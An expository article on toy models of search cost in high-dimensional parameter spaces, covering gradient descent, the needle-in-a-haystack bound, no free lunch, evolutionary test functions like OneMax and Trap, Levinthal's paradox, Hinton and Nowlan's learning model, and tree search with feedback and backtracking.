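# Toy models of search difficulty in high-dimensional parameter spaces

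## What is being searched, and how the cost of search is counted

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the network do its task well. The language models tested in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) had between half a billion and 32 billion weights. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, so researchers who want to know why such a search succeeds, or when it should fail, often use toy models. A toy model of search is an invented problem that shares some feature with real training and is simple enough that a short calculation gives the cost of the search. Examples include blind search for a single hidden target, a walk down a tree of choices, and a descent across a landscape of random heights.

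### Weights, loss and descent

A network's parameter space is the set of all possible settings of its weights, with one dimension per weight. D is the number of dimensions.

The smallest instructive case has D = 2. A single artificial neuron receives a number x and outputs w₁x + w₂. It has two training examples, with right answers of 3 for x = 1 and 7 for x = 3. The loss is a number that measures how badly a setting of the weights performs, and here it can be the average squared error. With both weights at zero, the neuron outputs 0 for both examples, so the loss is (9 + 49)/2 = 29. Plotting the loss as a height above a flat map with coordinates w₁ and w₂ gives a surface called the loss landscape. Here it is a bowl whose lowest point is at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, where the neuron gets both answers right and the loss is zero.

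Gradient descent searches for weights with low loss by following the slope of the loss downward. The gradient is a list of D slopes, one for each weight. At the starting point it is (−24, −10), so a tiny increase in w₁ lowers the loss at a rate of 24 per unit, and one in w₂ lowers it at a rate of 10 per unit. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.05, the weights move to (1.2, 0.5) and the loss drops from 29 to 5.05. The procedure then computes the gradient at the new point and steps again.

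Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces the computation in each step by estimating the gradient from a random batch of the data. A batch containing only the first example gives an estimate of (−6, −6), and one containing only the second gives (−42, −14). Neither is the true gradient, but their average is, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. The saving is enormous with billions of training examples, since no step has to read them all.

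A real network passes its input through many layers of neurons with non-linear functions between them. Its loss landscape need not be bowl-shaped, so descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the lowest point.

### What a toy model can and cannot establish

A toy model isolates one feature of a search so that its effect on the cost of the search can be calculated. For example, one can measure how much partial credit helps by comparing two invented searches that differ only in whether they give it. Partial credit here means any score that improves, however slightly, as a candidate gets closer to the target. Real networks do not allow such a clean comparison, because changing one property of a network usually changes several others.

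However, the answer holds only for a searcher with the same information as the one in the model. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, illustrates this with a deliberately trivial example. If the loss is the squared distance to some point a, a program that outputs a whatever its input finds the minimum without any search. We can say how hard a problem is only after specifying a class of problems and what the searcher may learn about the one at hand.

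By the mid-1980s, theorists had proved, for the main classes of bowl-shaped problems, how many evaluations any method must make if it can only submit points and read off values and slopes. They also had methods that reached those limits. Interior-point methods, which came later, generally beat these supposedly unbeatable methods wherever both applied. The proofs were still correct, because they covered only methods that could not use the problem's internal structure, and interior-point methods did use it. The same caution applies to every toy model of training. A proof that blind search needs 10³⁰ attempts applies to a training run only if the run is equally blind.

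### Three questions that sound alike

"How hard is it to find a good network?" can mean at least three things: how many tries it takes to find *any* solution, how many it takes to find *one particular* solution, and *which* solution a given method finds. A number that is right for one of these may be wildly wrong for another. Suppose a lock has a million combinations, and a thousand of them open it. A thief who guesses at random will need about a thousand tries to open the lock, but about a million to hit one particular working combination. If he instead counts up from 000000, he will always stop at the lowest working combination, however many others there are.

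The difference in difficulty between finding any solution and finding one particular solution can be much larger in a network than in the lock. Swapping two neurons of the same type within a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, but it moves the weights to a different point in parameter space. A layer of ten such neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, so unless two of the neurons have identical weights, each solution is one of at least that many equivalent points. The chance of hitting one particular point is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding a solution.

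*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2025) makes one claim on each side of this division. The first, about the cost of finding any solution, is that random sampling of parameter space has a vanishingly small chance of finding good weights. The second, about which solution the method finds, is that gradient descent settles into a single minimum and has no means of comparing it with other minima that might perform better on new data. Either claim could be true without the other. The paper is weak evidence for either, because it uses both as premises and its experiments search over a network's internal activations instead of its weights.

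### Queries, and the 1/p rule

A query is one evaluation of a candidate set of weights, which involves running the network with those weights on some data and computing the loss. Counting queries lets us compare search methods independently of hardware. Optimisation theorists count queries too, but call them oracle calls. Gasnikov and colleagues distinguish an oracle that returns only the value at a point from one that also returns the gradient. They also warn that the number of calls doesn't measure total arithmetic, because it leaves out how much computation each call takes. A query to a large network takes far more computation than a query to a small one.

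The simplest search of all is repeated guessing. Suppose each guess succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the expected number of guesses. The first guess always costs one query. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the searcher is back at the start with E guesses still to expect. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

A success rate of one in a thousand means a thousand guesses on average, but individual searches vary a good deal. When the success rate p is small, half finish within about 0.69/p guesses and one in a hundred takes more than 4.6/p. This spread hardly matters for the comparisons below, where the numbers of guesses differ by factors of a billion or more.

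The value of p depends as much on the distribution of guesses as on the target, so any quoted p needs to be reported with that distribution. Gan and Isola sample guesses near weights produced by earlier training, and they describe the probability that a guess is an improvement, the solution density, as the "hit rate" of random guessing. The hit rate near trained weights can be many orders of magnitude higher than the hit rate for weights drawn from scratch.

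Systematic search also becomes impractical in high dimensions, because the number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the standard illustration: covering a line of length 1 at a spacing of 0.01 takes 100 points, while covering a five-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10¹⁰. For a tiny network of 100 weights, the same calculation gives 10²⁰⁰ points.

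### Volume and angle in many dimensions

Two facts of geometry sit behind most of the toy models.

The volume of a ball in D dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power D, so a ball of half the radius has 2⁻ᴰ of the volume. That fraction is a quarter for a flat disc and about 10⁻³⁰ at D = 100. Suppose the good settings of 100 weights form a ball, and the searcher knows a ball of twice the radius that contains it. This is generous prior knowledge, since it fixes the scale of the answer to within a factor of two. By the 1/p rule, uniform guessing inside the larger ball still takes about 10³⁰ queries on average, or some 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second.

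The calculation assumes that all 100 weights matter. If only five of them affect the loss, and each of those has to land in the right half of its range, then the good region fills 1/32 of the box and the search takes about 32 guesses. The number of guesses depends on how many directions the target constrains, which may be far fewer than D. Finding out whether real solutions resemble the small ball or the five-weight case requires measurement.

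The other fact is that the cosine between a random direction in D dimensions and any fixed direction, such as the one from the current weights to a solution, has a typical size of 1/√D. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Bandeira and colleagues derive the typical size by writing the random direction as a list of D coordinates whose squares add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/D. Any fixed direction can serve as the first axis, and the cosine with that axis is the first coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√D.

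At D = one million, the typical cosine is 0.001, which corresponds to an angle within about 0.06 degrees of a right angle. A random step of length 1 therefore moves about 0.001 towards the solution or, just as often, away from it. A bound from the same book puts the chance of a cosine at least ten times the typical size, in either direction, below about 10⁻¹⁴.

| D | Share of a ball filled by a ball of half the radius | Typical cosine of a random direction |
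|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ | 0.001 |

Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to one another. A theorem in *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) implies that if 1,000 random points are drawn from a ball of radius 1 in a million dimensions, then with probability at least 99.9%, all of the roughly 500,000 pairs have an inner product (the cosine of the angle between them times their two lengths) no larger than 0.0064.

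As D grows, the volume share in the table falls exponentially, while the cosine falls only as 1/√D. The exponential rate applies when a searcher must land inside a small region by luck. If the searcher can tell whether a step helped a little, the square-root rate applies instead, and the search is slow but feasible.

### Why gradients are cheap

A searcher can also use the gradient instead of trying random directions. The obvious way to estimate the gradient, called finite differences, is to nudge one weight at a time and measure how the loss changes. Each gradient takes D + 1 queries. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, call this growth with the number of weights the main obstacle to using finite differences in machine learning.

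Backpropagation gets the same list of slopes, without the approximation error, from one run of the network forwards and one pass backwards. For the single neuron on the example x = 3, with both weights at zero, the forward run gives an output of 0, an error of −7 and a squared error of 49. The backward pass starts from the squared error, whose slope with respect to the output is 2 × (−7) = −14. The output rises by 1 for each unit increase in w₂, so the slope for w₂ is −14. It rises by 3 for each unit increase in w₁, so the slope for w₁ is −14 × 3 = −42. The backward pass calculates the −14 once and uses it for both weights. In a deep network, it reuses results in this way at every layer, so it handles each link in the computation only once, however many weights lie upstream of that link.

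Gasnikov and colleagues state this saving as a theorem. For any program built from a fixed set of elementary operations, computing the value and the whole gradient together takes at most a constant multiple of the work needed for the value alone, and the constant does not depend on D. This is usually called the cheap gradient principle. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the multiple is often about 4 to 5 for functions in general. For neural networks, the research organisation Epoch AI calculated that the backward pass takes between one and three times as many operations as the forward pass, and typically twice as many in deep networks trained on large batches. In that typical case, computing the loss and gradient together takes about as many operations as three forward passes. The main drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results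 of the forward pass.

In many kinds of layer, a forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each training example, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. For a network of a million weights, that is about 2 million operations. Backpropagation computes the loss and all million slopes in about 6 million operations, while finite differences would need about 2 trillion.

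For bowl-shaped losses, there are theoretical results on how those extra numbers affect the length of the search. According to the survey by Gasnikov and colleagues, plain gradient descent is guaranteed to bring the loss within 2LR²/(k + 4) of its minimum after k steps, where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and L limits how sharply the gradient can change from place to place. D does not appear in this formula, although in practice L and R may grow with D. A method that sees only exact loss values, two at a time, has a guarantee D times worse than that of the best gradient method. The losses of real networks are not bowl-shaped, but the formula is enough to show that having a billion dimensions does not by itself make a search hopeless.

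The gradient describes the slope at one point, and that slope may be useless. For example, the share of questions that a network answers correctly jumps as the weights change and is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This is one reason to train on a smoother loss. If that loss is flat too, all D numbers in the gradient are zero, and the searcher learns no more than from a plain guess.

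## Search with no signal, and what a small hint is worth

A short argument gives the exact length of a search on a completely flat loss, which is the baseline for measuring how much a hint helps. Much of the theory uses strings of bits instead of weights because the calculations are shorter. A string of n bits is like a network whose n weights can each take only two values.

### The needle problem

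In a needle-in-a-haystack problem on n bits, one hidden string scores 1 and all the others score 0. The searcher submits strings one at a time, learning the score of each, until it finds the hidden string. There are 2ⁿ strings, or about a million for n = 20 and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for n = 100.

A searcher who tries the strings in some order without repeats needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 queries on average, because the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, proved that no strategy does better. Suppose the target is chosen uniformly at random. After m different strings have failed, the 2ⁿ − m remaining strings are equally likely to be the target, since a target at any of them would have produced the same m zeros. Every order without repeats therefore takes the same number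 of queries on average. A randomized strategy picks among such orders at random, so it can't beat that average either. The bound holds even if the searcher has unlimited memory and computation between queries.

Guessing at random without keeping a record takes 2ⁿ queries on average by the 1/p rule, so remembering every past failure saves only about half the queries. Extra targets help more. If m strings score 1, enumeration takes (2ⁿ + 1)/(m + 1) queries on average. Even with a million targets among the 100-bit strings, though, the search would still take about 10²⁴ queries.

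An easy problem can become a needle problem if the scores give the searcher too little information. Droste and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest routes from one town to every other, which textbook methods solve quickly. Suppose a searcher can only submit a complete set of routes and see their total length, and every road outside one particular set is infinitely long. All the other sets then have the same infinite total. If the searcher instead sees the length of the route to each town separately, the number of queries grows only linearly.

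### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates. A method that moves towards higher scores therefore finds the maximum no sooner, on this average, than one that moves towards lower scores.

The theorem requires a finite number of candidates and possible scores, and it counts only distinct queries. Its most important condition is that every assignment of scores has equal weight. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments. If the searcher queries A and sees a 1, four assignments remain. B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does C. A score of 0 for A would have left the same even split, so querying A doesn't help the searcher choose between B and C.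 The same is true with more candidates, because almost all assignments are patternless lists of scores.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not require equal weight on every assignment. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which candidate gets which score, in any of its problems, always gives a problem in the set. The needle problems on n bits form such a set, because moving the single 1 to another string gives another needle problem. The enumeration bound is therefore a special case of no free lunch.

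Suppose the score counts how many of three bits match a hidden string. Each of the eight possible hidden strings defines one problem, but shuffling the scores of any one problem produces 1,120 different assignments of scores to strings. The set of eight is therefore far from closed under shuffling, and a searcher can exploit the pattern its members share. Igel and Toussaint report that closed sets make up a negligible share of all possible sets of problems, and that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed.

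Network training does not meet the condition either. A small change in the weights usually produces a small change in the loss, and shuffling would destroy that relationship. The no-free-lunch result is therefore not evidence that training is as hard as finding a needle. But Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in a problem doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to match that structure.

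### Partial credit, one function at a time

Researchers in evolutionary computation, which studies search methods based on mutation and selection, have a small set of test functions that differ in how much credit they give and when. They often measure the difficulty of these functions with the simplest evolutionary method, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. As Wegener (2000) describes it in *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms*, the algorithm starts from a random string of n bits. At each step, it copies the current string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, so one bit flips on average. The copy replaces the original if it scores at least as well.

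**OneMax** scores a string by its number of ones, so the target is the string of all ones. The algorithm treats ones and zeros alike, so its running time is the same when the score counts matches with any hidden string, as *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) notes. When k bits are wrong, the chance that a step corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the expected wait for an improvement is at most en/k steps. Adding these waits as k falls to 1 gives a total of about e·n·ln n, or about 1,250 steps at n = 100. A score that gives only the number of correct bits, and not their positions, therefore reduces the search from 10³⁰ queries to about a thousand.

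The credit for each bit can also be very uneven. Wegener shows that the running time stays within a constant factor of n log n for any weighted sum of the bits with positive weights, including one where the first bit is worth 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the last is worth 1. The algorithm only checks whether a score went down, so an exact score is useful however small the differences are. Noise would change this because it can hide small differences.

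**LeadingOnes** counts the ones before the first zero. The string 1101111 scores 2, and its last four ones don't count until the third bit becomes 1. The score improves only when the first zero flips, which has a probability of about 1/n at each step. The leading ones must also stay unchanged, which raises the average wait for an improvement to about 1.72n steps. About half of the later bits are already ones by chance when the algorithm reaches them, so it needs only about n/2 improvements, or 0.86n² steps in total. The exact formula in *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis* (2020) gives about 8,570 steps at n = 100, about seven times the figure for OneMax, so rewarding bits only in a fixed order evidently doesn't slow the search very much.

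It becomes expensive when the steps between credits get larger. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, studied a version of LeadingOnes that divides the string into blocks and gives credit for a block only when all its bits are ones. Their formula, which holds for blocks much shorter than the string, gives these approximate costs at n = 100:

| Bits per block | Expected steps |
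|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 |
| 5 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 |

A single block of 100 bits is a needle problem. With more blocks, each is a smaller needle problem whose search time grows exponentially with its length, while the number of blocks only multiplies that time. Search time therefore depends mostly on how many bits the searcher must get right at once to earn more credit. The same idea returns in network training, where it is called the leap.

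**Jump** interrupts OneMax with a gap just before the target. The target and strings with up to n − k ones score as in OneMax, apart from a constant. Strings in the gap, with more than n − k ones but fewer than n, score worse than those on either side. The algorithm quickly climbs to n − k ones and then has to flip exactly the k remaining zeros in one step. The formula for that chance in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives a wait of about 2.7 million steps for n = 100 and k = 3, and about 2.5 × 10²⁰ for k = 10. At k = 15 the wait is slightly longer than on a needle problem of the same size.

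These figures depend on the method as well as the function. Wegener reports that an algorithm that keeps many strings and combines pairs of them solves Jump in time of order n² log n when the gap is constant. Bambury, Bultel and Doerr (2021) note in *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* that Jump is unusual in that the only way out of its local optimum leads straight to the global one. A local optimum with other exits could be easier to escape.

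**Needle** gives no credit before the target. The (1+1) algorithm accepts every copy, since all the scores are equal, and wanders at random. Doerr and Kelley derived its exact expected running time for any flip probability p:

E = Σ C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2p)ʲ), summed over j from 1 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of n. At p = 1/2 every copy is a fresh random string and the sum is 2ⁿ − 1, which is the cost of blind guessing without the starting guess. At p = 1/n the cost is about 1.58 × 2ⁿ. The extra 58% is waste: no bit flips in about 37% of steps, so the algorithm submits the same string again. This does not contradict no free lunch, because that theorem leaves repeated queries out of the count.

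A search can be slow even when some small change always improves the score. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998) proved this in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* with a function for which flipping some single bit raises the score of every string except the target. The improvements follow a path of exponential length, on which each step makes very little progress and shortcuts are improbable. For a search to be quick, partial credit must therefore be frequent and lead to the target by a short path.

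### When the hint is wrong

**Trap** scores a string by its number of ones, like OneMax, except that a single hidden string, in the worst case all zeros, has the highest score. In that case, the (1+1) algorithm climbs to the string of all ones and must then flip all n bits in one step to reach the target. The chance of that is n⁻ⁿ, so the expected running time is of order nⁿ, or about 10²⁰⁰ steps at n = 100. Trap is essentially the hardest function for this algorithm, whose expected time never exceeds nⁿ on any function of n bits (Doerr, 2020, *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*).

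| Function | When the score improves | Running time of the (1+1) algorithm | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | with every correct bit | e·n·ln n | 1.3 × 10³ |
| LeadingOnes | with correct bits, in order | 0.86n² | 8.6 × 10³ |
| Jump, gap of 3 | with every correct bit, up to the gap | about e·n³ | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| Needle | only at the target | 1.58 × 2ⁿ | 2.0 × 10³⁰ |
| Trap | with every wrong bit, and at the target | order of nⁿ | about 10²⁰⁰ |

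On Trap, the algorithm takes about 10¹⁷⁰ times as long as it would with no hint. The harm comes from following the hint, since a searcher can ignore the misleading scores and enumerate. Droste and colleagues proved that if the hidden string can be anywhere, the best strategy for Trap needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 queries, exactly as for Needle. Doerr cites a version of the algorithm that cycles through different flip probabilities, up to about one half, and needs at most 4ⁿ log₂ n steps on any function. That is about 10⁶¹ steps at n = 100, which is still hopeless but fewer than the original algorithm takes on Trap by a factor of about 10¹³⁹. A searcher who isn't sure of the hint can limit the damage by occasionally making a large random change.

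### Levinthal's paradox: a small bias at every position

The test functions above give exact scores, and the (1+1) algorithm never accepts a worse one. A folding protein can move to a worse state because heat keeps disturbing the parts that are already right, so it is a good case for asking how strong a hint has to be.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape in seconds or less. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) starts from the standard calculation. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds, and if each bond has three possible states, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ configurations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At 10¹³ configurations a second, trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years.

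Another example, from Richard Dawkins, is typing a 28-character line from *Hamlet* on a keyboard with 27 keys. Typing at random would take about 10⁴⁰ keystrokes. If every correct letter stays fixed, the line takes about 105 rounds of 28 attempts, or roughly 3,000 keystrokes. But fixing correct letters permanently is a very strong hint, and the question is whether a weaker hint would be enough.

In their model, each of N bonds is either correct or incorrect, and it changes independently of the others. An incorrect bond becomes correct at rate k₁, and a correct one becomes incorrect at rate k₀. Let ν be the number of incorrect states per bond and U the energy penalty for being in one. Physicists compare such energies with kT, the typical energy of thermal jostling at temperature T. The ratio of the two rates is

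K = k₀/k₁ = ν·e^(−U/kT),

and the mean time until all the bonds are correct for the first time is approximately

time ≈ (1 + K)ᴺ / (N·k₀).

In the long run, each bond is correct for a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time, so all N are correct at once for a fraction 1/(1 + K)ᴺ. Any of the N bonds can end that state by going wrong, so each visit to it lasts about 1/(N·k₀). Dividing this duration by the fraction of time spent in the state gives the time between visits, about (1 + K)ᴺ/(N·k₀), which explains the formula. This is the 1/p rule, with p raised by the bias.

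With N = 100, ν = 2 and the paper's illustrative value of a billion per second for k₁, the formula gives:

| Penalty U, in units of kT | K | Base, 1 + K | Mean time to fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 | about 400,000 years |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 | about 1 second |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.10 | about 1.3 millionths of a second |

A penalty of 2kT makes a single bond correct about 79% of the time instead of 33%. This modest bias shortens the search by a factor of more than 10³⁶ because the improvement multiplies over a hundred bonds.

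The time is still exponential in N, so a fixed penalty per bond eventually fails as the problem grows. The bias has reduced the base from 3 to 1.27, which is enough for 100 bonds but not for 1,000, where the formula gives about 4 × 10⁹² seconds with the same penalty. To keep the time near one second for 1,000 bonds, the penalty has to rise to about 4.4kT. In general, K has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, and since K falls exponentially with U, the penalty need only grow with the logarithm of N.

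The model is a deliberately crude account of real proteins. It treats every bond as independent and includes only one of the many kinds of energy involved. Zwanzig and colleagues don't expect it to be directly useful in the theory of folding, but the general idea has held up. In *The Levinthal paradox*, Karplus (1997) reviewed how the field had replaced the idea of random search with that of a bias towards the folded state over much of the energy surface. He credited this change mainly to statistical models and simulations of simplified chains. Such a bias allows many routes to the folded state, so theorists no longer need to postulate a specific pathway.

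The assumption that positions are independent is also the main concern when applying the result to other searches. In the model, each bond tends towards its correct state regardless of its neighbours' states. If a part helps only when other parts are already correct, as in the block version of LeadingOnes, there is no such bias at the start.

### Hinton and Nowlan: learning as a source of hints

When a search gives no partial credit, a second search running inside it can sometimes provide some. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with a neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one pattern of present and absent connections gave an organism any advantage, so for evolution alone this was a needle-in-a-haystack problem with 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates.

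Each connection has its own gene with three possible forms. A 1 means the connection is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a ? leaves it to a switch that the organism can set during its life. The organism learns by setting all its switches at random on each trial, and the switches freeze if the complete pattern is ever correct. Offspring inherit the genes, including the question marks, but not the switch settings their parents learned.

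An organism with 12 genes set correctly and 8 question marks has a 1/2⁸ = 1/256 chance of success on each trial, so it will probably find the pattern within a few hundred trials. With 15 correct genes and 5 question marks, it needs about 32 trials on average. Organisms with more correct genes learn the pattern sooner or more reliably, and so leave more offspring. Learning therefore creates a fitness slope around the one correct combination of genes. An organism with even one wrong gene still can't find the pattern, however many trials it makes.

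In the simulation, the population that could learn found the good network after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms. Evolution without learning never found it. Even if it had, mating with a different organism would usually have broken up the pattern. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that a successful organism leaves more than one successful offspring on average with learning, but fewer than one without it, so the discovery dies out. The question marks didn't disappear completely, because an organism can guess the last few switches in a few trials and gains little from having them fixed at birth.

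Learning beats the needle bound if we count organisms, but not if we count every learning trial as a query. When every trial counts, the bound of Droste and colleagues implies that no combination of evolution and learning can find a randomly placed pattern in fewer than about 524,000 trials on average. A thousand organisms making a thousand trials each would use a million in a single generation. Learning still helps by reducing the resources each query takes, which is compatible with Hinton and Nowlan's claim. They argue that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a whole new organism, and that it takes far fewer resources.

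Hinton and Nowlan also acknowledge other limits of the model. An organism must be able to recognise the good pattern when it comes up, so that ability has to evolve first. They call the single spike of fitness an extreme case, and concede that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think natural search spaces already contain "nice hills". Later researchers proposed a number of more efficient ways to find the same spike. Twenty years on, *Hinton & Nowlan's computational Baldwin effect revisit* (2007) still described the issue as open to debate.

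### What a near miss is worth

Zwanzig and colleagues varied the strength of the hint. Its reach matters as well. Take a hidden string of 100 bits and let the score count the correct bits, but only for strings with at most r bits wrong. All the others score zero. The searcher first guesses at random until a guess lands inside the region that gives credit, and then climbs to the target in at most about a thousand steps, as on OneMax. A random string has about 50 bits wrong, so the cost of the guessing depends heavily on r:

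| Credit begins at | Random guesses needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 30 bits wrong | about 25,000 |
| 20 bits wrong | about 2 billion |
| 10 bits wrong | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0 bits wrong (a needle) | about 10³⁰ |

Given a solution, one can therefore test whether a problem resembles a needle by changing the solution slightly and comparing the altered version's score with that of a random candidate. On OneMax with n = 100, a string with one wrong bit scores 99 and a random string scores 50 on average. On Needle, both score zero. On Trap with the all-zeros target, the string with one wrong bit scores 1 and the random string scores 50 on average, so the test also detects a misleading hint. The test needs repeating at several distances from the solution, because on Jump with a gap of 3, a string with one wrong bit scores very badly, while a string with three wrong bits scores almost as well as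 the target.

A difference in these scores removes the main reason to expect a hopeless search, though it doesn't guarantee a fast one, as the exponentially long path shows. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that, under certain circumstances, similarity between the scores of neighbouring candidates is enough for local search to outperform blind search.

For a neural network trained on a smooth loss, parameters close enough to the solution always score almost as well as the solution itself. But their advantage over a random guess might extend only a tiny distance, or be too faint to detect through the noise of random batches, which is roughly what happens in parity learning. An estimate that treats training as a needle problem implicitly assumes one of these two cases, so that a near miss at any distance the searcher can realistically reach scores no better than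 a random guess.

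## Tree search: a solution built from a sequence of choices

The search for a proof or a route can be drawn as a tree, since each is built one choice at a time. The root is the starting point, each node below it is a partial solution until the leaves, and the branches leaving a node are the options for the next choice. The branching factor b is the number of options at each choice, and the depth d is the number of choices from the root to a leaf. The tree has bᵈ leaves, each a complete candidate solution. In the simplest version, only one leaf is correct, and how long it takes to find depends on how often the searcher gets feedback on the way down.

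### Feedback at the end, at every step, or every few steps

A lock with six dials of ten digits each has b = 10 and d = 6. If the lock gives no feedback until all six digits are right, finding the combination is a needle-in-a-haystack problem with bᵈ = 1,000,000 leaves, and the searcher may have to try them all.

Now suppose the lock is worn, so each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit if the dials before it are already correct. The searcher finds the first digit in at most ten tries, leaves that dial alone and moves on to the second. The whole search takes at most b × d = 60 tries.

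A lock that clicks only when a pair of dials is right falls in between. Each pair has 100 combinations and there are three pairs, so the search takes at most 300 tries. In general, feedback every j levels divides the search into d/j smaller needle problems with bʲ candidates each:

cost = (d/j) × bʲ.

Setting j = 1 gives the 60 tries and j = d gives the million.

| Feedback | At most, for d = 6 | At most, for d = 60 |
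|---|---|---|
| after every choice | 60 | 600 |
| every 2 choices | 300 | 3,000 |
| every 3 choices | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| every 6 choices | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| only at the end | 1,000,000 | 10⁶⁰ |

As with the blocks of LeadingOnes, a lock with ten times as many dials takes only ten times as many tries if the gaps between clicks stay the same. If the gaps are uneven, each gap of length g adds bᵍ tries, so the longest gap accounts for nearly all of them. A six-dial lock that clicks after the first, second and last dials takes up to 10 + 10 + 10,000 = 10,020 tries, while one that clicks after every second dial takes up to 300.

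These formulas make three assumptions about the search, and some of the models below relax one or another of them. First, the choices are discrete, since b is otherwise undefined. A weight in a neural network can take a continuous range of values, and a small change to it can bring a small improvement. Second, the choices are made in a fixed order. The fifth dial cannot click until the first four are correct, whereas OneMax gives credit for correct bits in any order. Third, each query tests a single option, whereas a gradient step adjusts every weight at once.

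### Mistakes that the searcher cannot undo

The worn lock's clicks are always accurate, but feedback on a partial solution is often less reliable, as when a chess player judges a move by how the position looks. Suppose the searcher makes each choice correctly with probability q, independently of the others, and cannot go back. A run of d choices succeeds only if every choice is right, which has probability qᵈ.

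With q = 0.9, a run of 6 choices succeeds 53% of the time, a run of 60 succeeds 0.18% of the time, and a run of 600 succeeds with probability about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. An even chance of success requires q to be about 98.85% for 60 choices and 99.88% for 600. This corresponds to an error rate per choice of about 0.69/d, which has to shrink in inverse proportion to the length of the solution, much as K does in the protein model.

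Restarting is the simplest remedy. By the 1/p rule, the searcher needs 1/qᵈ runs on average, which is 556 runs for q = 0.9 and d = 60, or about 33,000 choices. This is a great improvement on a blind search of 10⁶⁰ leaves with ten options per choice, but it still grows exponentially with d. If mistakes show up immediately, the searcher can abandon each run at the first wrong choice, which reduces the total to about 5,600 choices. The exponent is the same because each run still starts from the root.

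Saving progress changes the exponent. If the searcher can check its position every j choices and return to the last confirmed point after a failure, each stretch of j choices takes 1/qʲ attempts on average. The total is

(d/j) × j × (1/q)ʲ = d/qʲ choices.

For q = 0.9, d = 60 and a check every ten choices, the searcher makes about 172 choices instead of 33,000. Checking after every choice reduces this to 67. The number of attempts, (d/j) × (1/q)ʲ, is the lock formula with 1/q in place of b, so a searcher that is right 90% of the time needs as many attempts as a blind one with 1.11 options per choice.

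### Dead ends and backtracking

A searcher that can undo choices does not need to know in advance which points are safe to return to. Depth-first search follows one branch until it hits a dead end, then returns to the most recent node with an untried option. How much this backtracking helps depends on how quickly wrong branches fail, and random trees are a simple case where we can calculate the benefit.

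McDiarmid proved in *Probabilistic Analysis of Tree Search* that if each node's number of children is drawn independently from the same distribution, a depth-first search visits at most d + 1 nodes on average before it reaches depth d or exhausts the tree. Suppose each node has two children with probability 3/4 and none with probability 1/4. About a third of such trees die out. A search that picks branches at random and never backtracks reaches depth 60 with probability (3/4)⁶⁰, or about one in 31 million. Depth-first search visits at most 61 nodes on average, and it always finds a path to depth 60 if there is one. It visits so few nodes because the only subtrees it searches completely are those that die out before the target depth, and these are usually small.

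Looking ahead does not make up for being unable to backtrack. One of the methods McDiarmid analysed examines every node L levels down, moves to the best, and repeats, but never backtracks. The node it chooses may have no children, however good it looks, so in the same example the chance of reaching depth d is at most (3/4) raised to the power d/L. With L = 10, the chance of reaching depth 600 is at most one in 31 million.

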